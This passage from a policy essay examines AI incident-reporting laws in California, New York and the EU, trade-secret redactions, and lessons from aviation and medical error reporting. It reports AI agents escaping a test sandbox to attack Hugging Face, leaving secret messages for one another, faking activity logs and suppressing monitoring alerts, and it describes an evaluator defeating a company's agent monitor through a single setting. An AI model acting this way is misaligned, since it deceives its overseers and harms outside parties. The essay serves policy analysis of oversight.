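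The argument concerns competitors, but part of it also applies to officials. A company accused of fear-mongering over a test result can answer that the law required it and its rivals to publish such results. It can't say the same of the essays and interviews that drew most of the accusations, because no law requires those.

In the earlier formula, a fine adds to the penalty for silence, $s$. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes at its August 2026 revenue rate of $65 billion a year, so the fine alone will do little to deter the company. A public finding that it broke a safety law might deter it, since customers and plaintiffs' lawyers would read the finding.

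A duty to disclose can also weaken the incentive to test, as Matthews and Postlewaite showed, and SB 53 is open to this problem. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from their internal use of models, according to the bill's digest, as reproduced by Sidley. A developer that assessed nothing would have nothing to summarise. The law limits this problem by requiring each large developer to publish a framework for assessing risk and by penalising false statements about following it, but the developer writes the framework. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the general problem that if a risk assessment triggers the duty to report and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, a company gains by skipping them or doing them badly.

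### Who must report what, and when

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its heavier duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these large developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish a transparency report before releasing a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report summarises the model's abilities, limitations and safety assessment results.

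Even if the law had been in force in 2025, it might not have covered that year's late and missing model cards. In October 2025, outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded its computing threshold, including recent OpenAI and xAI models, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Developers also decide how much detail a summary needs, so a company wanting less attention could comply with a shorter one.

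Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services rather than the public. Members of the public can also file them, so a victim such as Hugging Face can report an incident if the developer does not. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The two laws differ mainly in how they handle incidents and whistleblowers.

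| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
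| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblowers | Can sue and recover legal fees | No special protection in the final act | Covered by the EU's general whistleblower directive |

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows only 72 hours, but they run from the developer's own determination that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to the governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer in New York could therefore spend a month deciding whether an event qualifies and still report it on time. Neither deadline starts running before a company knows of the incident, so a developer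 that finds an old incident while searching past transcripts isn't late merely because of the incident's age.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). California and New York have no such requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York's legislature dropped a similar one, along with whistleblower protections, before the final version of the state's AI safety law.

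The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which Meta declined to do in 2025. The code sets reporting deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Officials may learn a good deal that the public doesn't, because signatories give the European AI Office a detailed report on each model but publish only a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk.

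California's whistleblower rules protect some employees who report AI risks, even if their company chooses not to disclose those risks. A developer may not retaliate against covered employees who disclose information about catastrophic risks, and it must set up a channel for them to raise concerns internally. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, and the developer may have to pay their legal fees, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. But the law covers only staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem has less protection.

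### Why the Hugging Face breach fell outside

OpenAI arguably had no duty under SB 53 to tell anyone about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words as California, so their laws would have made no difference.

Arnold and Llerena went through the definition. It has four categories, and three of them require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer, and it has three conditions:

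1. The model used deceptive techniques to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
3. The way it did so demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

On the second condition, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the law's wording supports their reading. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability, not to see whether agents would deceive OpenAI or attack a stranger.

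When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the first condition was also in doubt, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. On August 10, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. METR's report, published 16 days later, described agents leaving secret messages for one another and faking parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deception to get around monitoring. The third condition would still be hard to meet because the damage was limited, although one could argue that hundreds of agents cooperating in an unplanned attack is relevant to catastrophic risk.

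A developer must decide within 15 days whether an event meets the definition's conditions, which outsiders needed six weeks and inside access to assess. Arnold and Llerena point out that incident reports exist to produce this kind of information, so a law shouldn't require the developer to have it before reporting. The EU code would probably have fitted the case better, because its category for serious cybersecurity breaches doesn't require an injury.

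A spokesperson for California's emergency office defended the law's narrow scope, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". If the office received reports of every minor escape from a test environment, it might miss the serious ones. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, a stronger bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. As its author and a candidate for Congress, he has an interest in saying so, but the bill would also have required annual outside audits, which might have exposed weak test environments earlier.

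Even a legally required report can contain very little information. Under New York's act, it gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Officials reading such a report about the Hugging Face incident would not have learned how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, or whether earlier incidents had given warning. Arnold and Llerena would extend the duty to unexpected events and security failures that hurt nobody. They would also require enough detail for officials to act on and give agencies the power to make rules and investigate. To limit the burden, they would allow longer deadlines for incidents that need no emergency response.

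Mission Local reports that SB 53's narrow definition didn't cover the similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta either. The law therefore didn't require Anthropic to publish its three cases in July.

### Trade secrets

Developers can also leave information out of the documents they must publish. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) examined bills then before the legislatures of California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. All four let a company redact whatever it considered necessary to protect its trade secrets, even if the published framework no longer made sense. The company had to describe and justify its redactions, but only as far as it could without revealing the secret.

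Almost any information a company keeps private can qualify as a trade secret if its secrecy has commercial value, including the fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability. Hattingh gives the example of a new, efficient testing method that competitors could copy once they knew the basic idea. The company could lawfully redact the whole method, leaving readers unable to judge whether the test was any good. A company could also claim secrecy for something merely embarrassing, because the bills gave the state no procedure for contesting the claim.

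SB 53 as enacted kept developers' right to redact, though they must retain the unredacted text for five years. A nervous developer can therefore lawfully redact bad news, and readers can't distinguish this from ordinary commercial caution.

Hattingh proposes barring companies from withholding trade secrets that the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, and having attorneys general review redactions. He thinks states should act early because, if AI developers get used to unlimited redaction, courts may later hold that they were entitled to it. The Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets as property if the owner reasonably expected them to stay secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not publish data that the pesticide maker had submitted under a promise of confidentiality, but could publish data submitted after the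 promise ended.

### What SB 53 produced in its first year

Nobody outside the state government can say how many incident reports California received in 2026, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law and the first annual summary, with companies' names removed, is not due until 2027. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put such laws into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat how officials should sort incoming incident reports as an open question.

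At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee on privacy and consumer protection, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Developers did publish frameworks and transparency reports, so she is unlikely to have meant that they ignored the law altogether, but legislators can't easily check whether developers meet its confidential duties. One of these is to file a quarterly summary of internal risk. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the libertarian Reason Foundation warns that companies must file even when nothing has changed, and that the summaries could become paperwork that nobody analyses.

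SB 53 had more visible effects on other lawmakers. Ziosi and colleagues credit it with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws. In September Newsom signed two more bills, one creating a framework for independent audits of AI systems and the other a state registry of auditors. After the summer's attack, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, called for a stronger SB 53. Newsom's November proposals would also let the state cap the use of AI to design its successors.

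The best evidence of how much developers leave unpublished came from an investigation, not from SB 53. On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under California's nuisance and unfair competition laws. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents of losing control of its agents but had told investigators of more than 80.

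If both numbers count the same kind of event, OpenAI published about a third of the incidents it knew about. This is the closest available estimate of $p$, the share of known problems that a developer publishes. It is rough because no court has tested the allegation, many of the 80 were not successful attacks, and OpenAI may have left out trivial cases or grouped several into one report. The numbers also don't show why the other incidents stayed private. Fear of officials is one possible reason, but so are lack of public interest and requests from victims.

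### What officials may do with a report

None of these laws gives AI developers the kind of immunity that aviation authorities give some pilots for what they report. The laws' protections restrict who can read a report but not how those readers may use it.

California's limits on sharing incident reports are loose. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, though they must consider trade secrets and public safety. The attorney general also enforces the law, so a developer that reports an incident to California has to assume that the official who might sue it will see the report, and that the Pentagon or the Federal Trade Commission could too.

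European law offers slightly more protection. The AI Act requires the authorities to keep information confidential, and the Commission must consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. Those commitments could reduce a fine but would not prevent one, and the rule rewards signing the code more than reporting a particular incident.

Bonta's lawsuit shows that an attorney general can also use voluntary disclosures against a developer. AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he cited OpenAI's announcement in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as well as a research report in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they improve. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that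 every major AI lab has identified.

Both documents helped the state, as a rival's lawyer would notice. The research report is the more worrying example because it describes a general finding, not an accident, and is what safety researchers want companies to publish. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency and of misleading the public about safety, and a company that had published all 80 incidents would have given him less basis for those accusations. The suit makes it riskier both to publish bad news and to hide it, and it is too early to tell which added risk developers will consider greater.

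Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. They suggest letting developers submit anonymised and combined reports, so that officials learn about a type of failure without punishing the company that found it. This would work for common failures, but a company that has had a spectacular incident would be easy to identify even without its name.

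### Federal promises and a recipient under the White House

The federal government has asked for disclosure but hasn't passed a law requiring it. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes the White House accord of September 29 as covering internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to it. The accord is voluntary, and by November the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. An auditor's report could reveal a great deal, but only if the company shares it with outsiders.

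Congress has considered several narrower measures. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced models to join a federal testing programme and provide information on request. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced that May by Senator Chuck Grassley, would protect employees who report dangers or violations, which would matter most in states without a law like California's. Senator Cynthia Lummis's liability bill comes closest to rewarding disclosure, because it would shield developers from some lawsuits if they published information about their models. Hattingh notes that they could redact trade secrets only if these were unrelated to the product's safety. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in September 2026. If Congress passes one, New York's new office can accept federal rules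 in place of its own for incident reports, according to Davis Polk.

Until then, the natural federal recipient for risk disclosures is the Commerce Department's testing centre, formerly CAISI and now CAISSI. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre. The centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's funding. Its director was hired and fired within days in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now acting director.

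A developer could reasonably share less with a centre that answers to the White House than with an independent one. After the president's "hoax" posts, it might worry that if it shared failed safety test results with the centre, they would reach people who want to use them against the company or would prefer to keep them quiet. Critics told AP they feared that officials might mute findings in deference to the industry. Muted findings would reassure a developer worried about bad publicity but make the centre less useful to everyone else.

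Some people see advantages in the move, since a centre close to the president might get more attention and money. Private disclosure can also work well when officials want the information, as Anthropic's briefings on its Mythos model showed. But CAISSI has stopped publishing its safety evaluations, and Congress began asking why in August. The public now learns almost nothing from what developers disclose to CAISSI in confidence.

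### Public reports, confidential reports and evaluators inside companies

Public reports let anyone check a developer's claims, but they give accusers, rivals and plaintiffs the same material. Public debate among outsiders improved the analysis of the Hugging Face attack. Confidential reports reduce the risk to developers and can include details that would help an attacker, but their value depends on whether the recipient is competent and willing to act. They can also bring out more incidents. OpenAI apparently told California's investigators about three times as many incidents as it told the public. That figure then appeared in a lawsuit, which may make other companies less forthcoming.

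Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's, don't have to rely on the developer to choose what to report. Charnock and colleagues describe two trials. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. Changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so the monitors were much less likely to look at it. METR thought the flaw would have been hard to spot without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. In the summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack.

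The second trial also shows how a host can limit what evaluators find. The evaluators could not query the model involved. Mission Local reports that OpenAI confined them to events between June 26 and July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May, and that they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. Their report described the agents' behaviour frankly but barely covered the company's. A developer worried about regulators would want such a report, because legal liability comes from the company's own conduct, though OpenAI may have wanted only a quick answer to a narrow question.

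Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access for evaluators, public reports at least every quarter, and a narrow right for the developer to redact sensitive material. Evaluators would keep editorial control and disclose whether redactions affected their conclusions. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where US regulators station at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Those inspectors have legal authority, but an AI company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave.

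Legal risk is the hardest part of the proposal. Evaluators' notes can become evidence, as a forensic report on a data breach did when a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand it over. Charnock and colleagues warn that while embedded assessments are voluntary, they expose well-meaning companies to this risk but not companies that refuse them, which could have "a chilling effect". They suggest that evaluators promise to tell the developer about any legal demand for their records and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. They also suggest contracts in which a developer promises not to sue evaluators who work in good faith, but such a contract can't bind an attorney general. Only a legislature or an agency can promise that an evaluator's findings will not be used against the company that allowed the assessment.

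## Aviation and medicine: what happened when reporting was protected

Nobody has promised AI developers that reports of their own mistakes will not count against them. Aviation regulators made pilots a similar promise in the United States in 1976 and in Denmark in 2001, and some American hospitals and states have tried related policies for doctors. Because these policies have known start dates, researchers can compare what people reported, or how often patients sued, before and after.

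### Why American pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, TWA flight 514 flew into a mountain in northern Virginia, killing 92 people. A United Airlines flight had a similar incident that October, but according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, news of it stayed within the company.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and punishes pilots who break its rules, opened a voluntary reporting programme the next spring. Most organisations representing pilots and air traffic controllers opposed it. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces their distrust to the FAA's earlier attempts to study near misses between aircraft. One scheme ran from 1968 to 1971. The agency withdrew its promise of immunity after about a year, and reports fell so far that it abandoned the scheme. Pilots also believed that the agency had manipulated or omitted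 data they had supplied.

The FAA then asked NASA to receive and analyse the reports instead. NASA employed researchers who studied human error in flying, and it had no power to punish pilots. Officials called it an "honest broker". The FAA recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the system, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. The organisations agreed to recommend the new arrangement to their members once the FAA had accepted some changes, including that the database would not name airlines or identify an aircraft's make and model.

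The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. Its report form has a detachable strip for the reporter's name. NASA staff first check whether a report describes a crime or an accident, and they pass such reports to the authorities with the name attached. For any other report, an analyst may telephone the reporter with questions, then deletes whatever could identify the people involved and returns the strip as a receipt. NASA keeps no copy of the strip. *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA's current guidance, states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

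In an example from Eisenbraun, a controller near Las Vegas cleared a pilot one dark night to descend to 3,500 feet and steered him over ground where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. The pilot landed safely and reported it. Another pilot had already reported the same thing, so NASA could see that the fault lay in the procedure, and the FAA changed it. By the end of 2023, NASA had sent out 7,436 safety alerts based on reports.

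### What the immunity covers

The FAA promises not to seek the reports or use them to punish anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. It may still hear about the same event from another source, such as a controller who watched it on radar. It can then investigate and record a violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
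2. It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
3. The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
4. The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

Originally, one timely report protected everyone involved in the incident. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed to abolish the waiver of penalties and keep only the anonymity. He told Congress that in 1976 and 1977 the agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and that immunity had blocked another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond argued that "freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability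 is quite another". His regional directors also thought the reports had taught the FAA nothing significant.

These were reasonable objections, because a regulator that never punishes careless pilots may end up with more of them. But Congressman John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee overseeing the FAA, found that the agency had caused much of the damage. In about 28% of the blocked cases, it had failed to ask NASA within the 45-day limit whether anyone had filed a report, and he blamed its equipment or procedures for another 40%. Only about 3% of the reports involved enforcement.

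The two sides compromised. They kept the waiver but limited it to the person who files the report, and they allowed the FAA to record a violation even when it imposes no penalty.

### What the growth in American reports shows

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received 1,464 reports in its first three months, according to its first quarterly account, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. It was receiving about 32,000 a year by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), and it received 106,087 in 2023. The system's newsletter, *CALLBACK*, now gives figures of more than 10,000 reports a month and over 2.3 million in total.

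Most of that growth is weak evidence of reduced fear. If people had lost their fear of punishment in 1976, reports should have jumped and then levelled off, but they went on rising for decades under much the same rules. Reporting became easier, which explains part of the rise. People now file more than 99% of reports electronically, according to a paperwork filing by NASA, and airlines may forward copies from their own internal reporting systems, so a pilot can report to both systems with one entry.

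The number of reports also depends on the number of flights. Reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. The FAA had not changed the immunity, and pilots had no new reason to fear NASA.

The Air Charter Safety Foundation faced the same ambiguity with a smaller scheme. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) recorded 210 reports in January and 146 in June. It suggested that winter weather brings more reports, that safety had improved, or that fewer people were taking part. The counts alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

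The jump in reports in 1976 is better evidence. Eisenbraun, relying on testimony to Congress, says reports rose roughly tenfold from the FAA's own programme the year before, which is too large an increase for growth in flying to explain. The FAA had apparently offered to waive penalties in 1975 as well, so the main changes were that reports went to somebody other than the FAA and that pilots' and controllers' organisations now supported the system. This suggests that people must trust the recipient before an offer of immunity has much effect. However, the witnesses who gave the figure wanted to keep the immunity, so they had reason to stress how badly the earlier programme had failed.

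The compromise of 1979 is a second test, because it weakened the protection. By March 1979 the system had received about 16,000 reports in just under three years, a little over 450 a month. Cheaney and Billings, in *Application of the Epidemiological Model in Studying Human Error in Aviation*, counted more than 25,000 after "four-plus years", which implies that 400 to 500 a month arrived after the change. The dates are too rough to rule out a modest fall. Pilots' groups had predicted that reporting would collapse under Bond's original plan, but it did not collapse under the milder compromise. Eisenbraun had foreseen that the total could mislead, because once each person needed their own report, several people might report the same incident. The number of reports could then hold steady while the number of incidents they covered fell.

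The content of the reports may be more persuasive than their number. More than 80% of the reports Cheaney and Billings counted described mistakes by flight crews or controllers, and the two found many reporters "not only willing but eager" to reveal their own errors. People rarely volunteer their errors to an employer or a regulator. But Bond pointed out that observers or third parties had reported six in ten of the incidents involving human error, so many of these reports were about someone else's mistake.

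### Denmark before and after 2001

In 1997 Denmark's freedom of information law forced its aviation regulator to release the contents of confidential incident reports. By 1998 the number of reports from the industry had fallen to half the 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by the regulator's director of quality and analysis. The release also led the accident investigation board to stop giving the regulator supplementary information.

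Air traffic controllers were not reporting cases in which aircraft had come too close together, because they feared punishment if they were partly to blame. In 2000 the chairman of the controllers' association described the obstacles to reporting on national television, and a parliamentary committee asked the industry to explain. Parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001.

The new law made reporting compulsory, confidential and free of punishment, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), which draws on an account by the head of incident investigation at the air traffic control company Naviair. Anyone who reports within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and from discipline at work, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence, or alcohol or drugs. People who fail to report can be fined. An official who reveals a report commits an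 offence, and the freedom of information law no longer applies to the reports. Employers may still retrain a controller or take away a certificate for safety reasons, but not as a punishment.

Naviair received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to GAIN Working Group E, an international group on aviation safety. Reports rose 65-fold partly because the regulator now required controllers to report many more kinds of event, including equipment failures and small departures from procedure. Losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, give a fairer comparison. Reports of these rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, about a threefold increase in the most serious and embarrassing kind of report.

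Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). If those reports had halved after 1997 and stayed at that level until the new law, a rise of 75% would have brought them back to about 88% of their 1996 level. Much of the gain among pilots would then have been a recovery from the drop caused by the forced release.

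The increase lasted. The regulator received 3,617 reports across all categories in 2002 and then averaged about 3,700 a year up to March 2007. The effect of novelty or a publicity campaign would probably have worn off by then.

It is impossible to say how much of the increase came from immunity, because Parliament introduced the duty to report, the fine and the confidentiality together. Naviair also held briefings for its controllers, let them report from any computer and set up a department of investigators who told them what had come of their reports. The Danish reform improved all four of the influences on reporting that Christensen lists: what people gain, what they fear, whether they know the system and whether it is easy to use.

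More incidents are unlikely to explain a threefold rise in reports in one year. Tracking reports over time can distinguish a change in incidents from a change in willingness to report. For example, reports of private aircraft entering runways without permission rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, after a safety campaign, then fell to 9 by 2006. Because the overall number of reports stayed level, the later fall probably reflects fewer incidents rather than renewed fear of reporting.

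The Netherlands had an experience similar to Denmark's in 1997. In 1998, a Delta Air Lines crew at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport had to abandon a take-off in poor visibility because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors brought a criminal case against three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. The journalist Moxon reports that incident reports from Dutch controllers then fell by 50%, and that the head of their organisation was still complaining about the effect when European officials met to discuss it.

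| Event | Change in reports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| FAA withdraws immunity from its near-miss scheme, around 1969 | Fell until the scheme was useless | Little detail survives |
| NASA replaces the FAA as recipient, 1976 | Up about tenfold | Pilots' organisations now support the system |
| FAA narrows the immunity, 1979 | Little visible change | Several people may report one incident |
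| Danish regulator has to release reports, 1997 | Down by half within a year | Operators angry at the regulator as well as afraid |
| Dutch prosecution of controllers after a 1998 incident | Down by half | – |
| Danish law of 2001 | Pilots up over 75%; controllers' reports of lost separation up about threefold | New duty, fine, forms, briefings and feedback |

The two falls by half are aviation's closest parallel to the effect that official hostility might have on AI developers. Each followed one identifiable act by the authorities, and the forms had not become harder to fill in. In the Dutch case the controllers escaped punishment, so the prosecution alone was enough to frighten their colleagues. EATM (2022), guidance for European air traffic services, cites aggressive media coverage as well as fear of the courts as deterrents to reporting. However, the evidence for each fall is a single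 figure from an organisation that wanted more protection for reporters.

### Hospitals that admit their errors

Doctors who make a mistake usually fear a lawsuit more than a regulator. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospital system began changing how it responded when patients were harmed, and the new programme was fully in place by early 2003. When something went wrong, staff investigated and told the patient what they found. If the hospital judged the care unreasonable, it apologised and offered compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. If it judged the care reasonable, it explained why and defended its doctors in court.

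*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) examined 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007. After the program began, new claims fell 36%, from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits and admissions, and lawsuits fell 65%, from 2.13 to 0.75. The typical time to settle a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95, and the hospital's liability costs fell by more than half.

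The study had no comparison hospital, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan during its later years, so the programme may have caused only part of the improvement. Some of the researchers had also run the programme. Still, the figures are fairly strong evidence against the flood of claims that hospital lawyers feared, since the hospital admitted its errors for several years without one.

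The study by Kachalia and colleagues is evidence about what disclosure costs, but it did not count how many errors doctors disclosed. The hospital's lawyers had probably overestimated that cost, $c$ in the earlier notation. A company that wrongly believes disclosure would be ruinous will stay silent, just as it would if it were right. Michigan also had an advantage that few others share. The hospital system employed its doctors and insured itself, so the same organisation decided whether to admit an error, paid the compensation and kept the savings.

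### Apology laws

Most American states have apology laws, which stop a patient from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice trial. Legislators hoped that doctors would apologise more freely and that patients who received an apology would be less likely to sue.

McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, tested this with eight years of claims data from a large insurer that covered 90% of the country's doctors in one specialty. Because states passed these laws at different times, the researchers could compare doctors in states with and without them, which Kachalia and colleagues could not do for Michigan. The laws did not reduce lawsuits. Doctors who did not regularly perform surgery became more likely to be sued, and the average payment to settle a claim against them rose. The laws made no substantial difference for surgeons.

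A likely reason is that an apology can alert a patient to a mistake. Patients know when a surgeon has operated on the wrong knee, but they may not suspect that a doctor missed an early sign of disease until the doctor apologizes. The law keeps the apology out of court, but the patient can still hire a lawyer, obtain the medical records and prove the mistake another way.

The two studies are compatible. At Michigan the apology came with an investigation and an offer of money, so patients had less reason to sue. Apology laws gave patients the information but nothing else. An AI law that barred courts from using a developer's incident report as evidence, but let plaintiffs and prosecutors use it to find the underlying records, would resemble an apology law. A developer that relied on such a law could end up worse off than one that did not disclose.

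The insurer's data cover claims, not conversations between doctors and patients, so this study can't show whether doctors apologised more either. Researchers have mostly relied on surveys for that. In *Survey Shows That At Least Some Physicians Are Not Always Open or Honest with Patients* (Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues, 2012), about a fifth of the 1,891 American doctors surveyed said that in the previous year they had not fully disclosed a mistake to a patient because they feared a lawsuit. This is unusually direct evidence of a chilling effect, since the doctors themselves gave fear as their reason for withholding information. Nobody has published an equivalent survey of the staff who write system cards.

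Doctors may also cite fear of lawsuits because it is the easiest excuse to give. *US and Canadian Physicians' Attitudes and Experiences Regarding Disclosing Errors to Patients* (Gallagher, Waterman and colleagues, 2006) found that doctors in the two countries had similar attitudes to disclosure, although Canadian doctors face far fewer lawsuits. Doctors' estimates of how likely a lawsuit was did not predict whether they supported telling patients about errors. Most thought that disclosing a serious error would be very difficult, which suggests that shame and awkwardness matter as well. If so, legal protection can remove only some of the reasons for silence.

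### How far the comparison with AI developers holds

Experts disagree about how much AI policy can borrow from other dangerous industries. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) describe three camps in *Catastrophic Liability*. One thinks existing safety controls need only small adjustments, another finds aviation's methods useful but insufficient without continuous monitoring, and a third would choose a different legal tool for each kind of harm. They side with the third, and also argue that thorough documentation reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers. The Michigan results fit that claim, but the apology laws suggest that the effect depends on what comes with the disclosure.

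The most important difference is who controls the punishment. The official penalties pilots fear most are a fine and the loss of their licence, and the FAA can waive both because it imposes both. No single agency can offer an AI developer the same protection. If the Federal Trade Commission promised leniency, a state attorney general could still sue, the Pentagon could cancel a contract, customers could leave and the president could criticise the company on social media. Developers that sell shares may also have to tell investors about a serious risk that they have reported to the government in confidence.

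Anonymity is also harder to provide in AI than in aviation. Danish aviation had more than 6,000 licence holders when its reform began, and NASA receives reports from a far larger population, so thousands of people could have written an unnamed report. Only a few companies train frontier models. Pilots' organisations insisted that the American database leave out the airline and the aircraft model, and the reports were still useful because hazards such as a confusing runway sign affect every airline. An AI incident report without the developer or the model would often lack the information that matters, and readers could probably guess both anyway. Confidentiality rules like those in California's law keep reports from the public but do not hide the company's identity from officials.

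The rarity of these events is a weaker objection than it seems. Catastrophes are rare in aviation too, and the American reporting system exists to collect the smaller events that precede them. OpenAI allegedly told California investigators of more than 80 incidents, and Anthropic had to search hundreds of millions of transcripts to find its cases. Incidents in which a model exceeds its permitted scope without harming anyone may be common enough to study as a group, particularly if several developers pooled their reports.

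The aviation rules would have protected reports of only some of the 2026 incidents. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with names attached, so a report of the attack on Hugging Face, which involved an outside victim and a possible crime, would probably not have been protected. The false visa applications fit the rules better. The British regulator promises not to prosecute inadvertent breaches that it learns of only through a report, except in cases of gross negligence, and the State Department had apparently not noticed the forms until Anthropic told it. The American ten-day limit for reporting would also have been more lenient than officials were with Anthropic, because it runs from when a person knew or should have known of the violation, though people could still argue about whether a developer should have searched its records sooner.

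Other conditions would work badly for developers. A pilot loses the waiver for five years after the FAA finds a violation. Pilots fly one aircraft at a time and may go a whole career without a violation, but a company running millions of AI agents could lose its protection in the first month and have no further reason to report. Bond's complaint about blank forms would also apply, since a large developer could report everything that looked odd and claim immunity for all of it.

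### Who could play NASA's part

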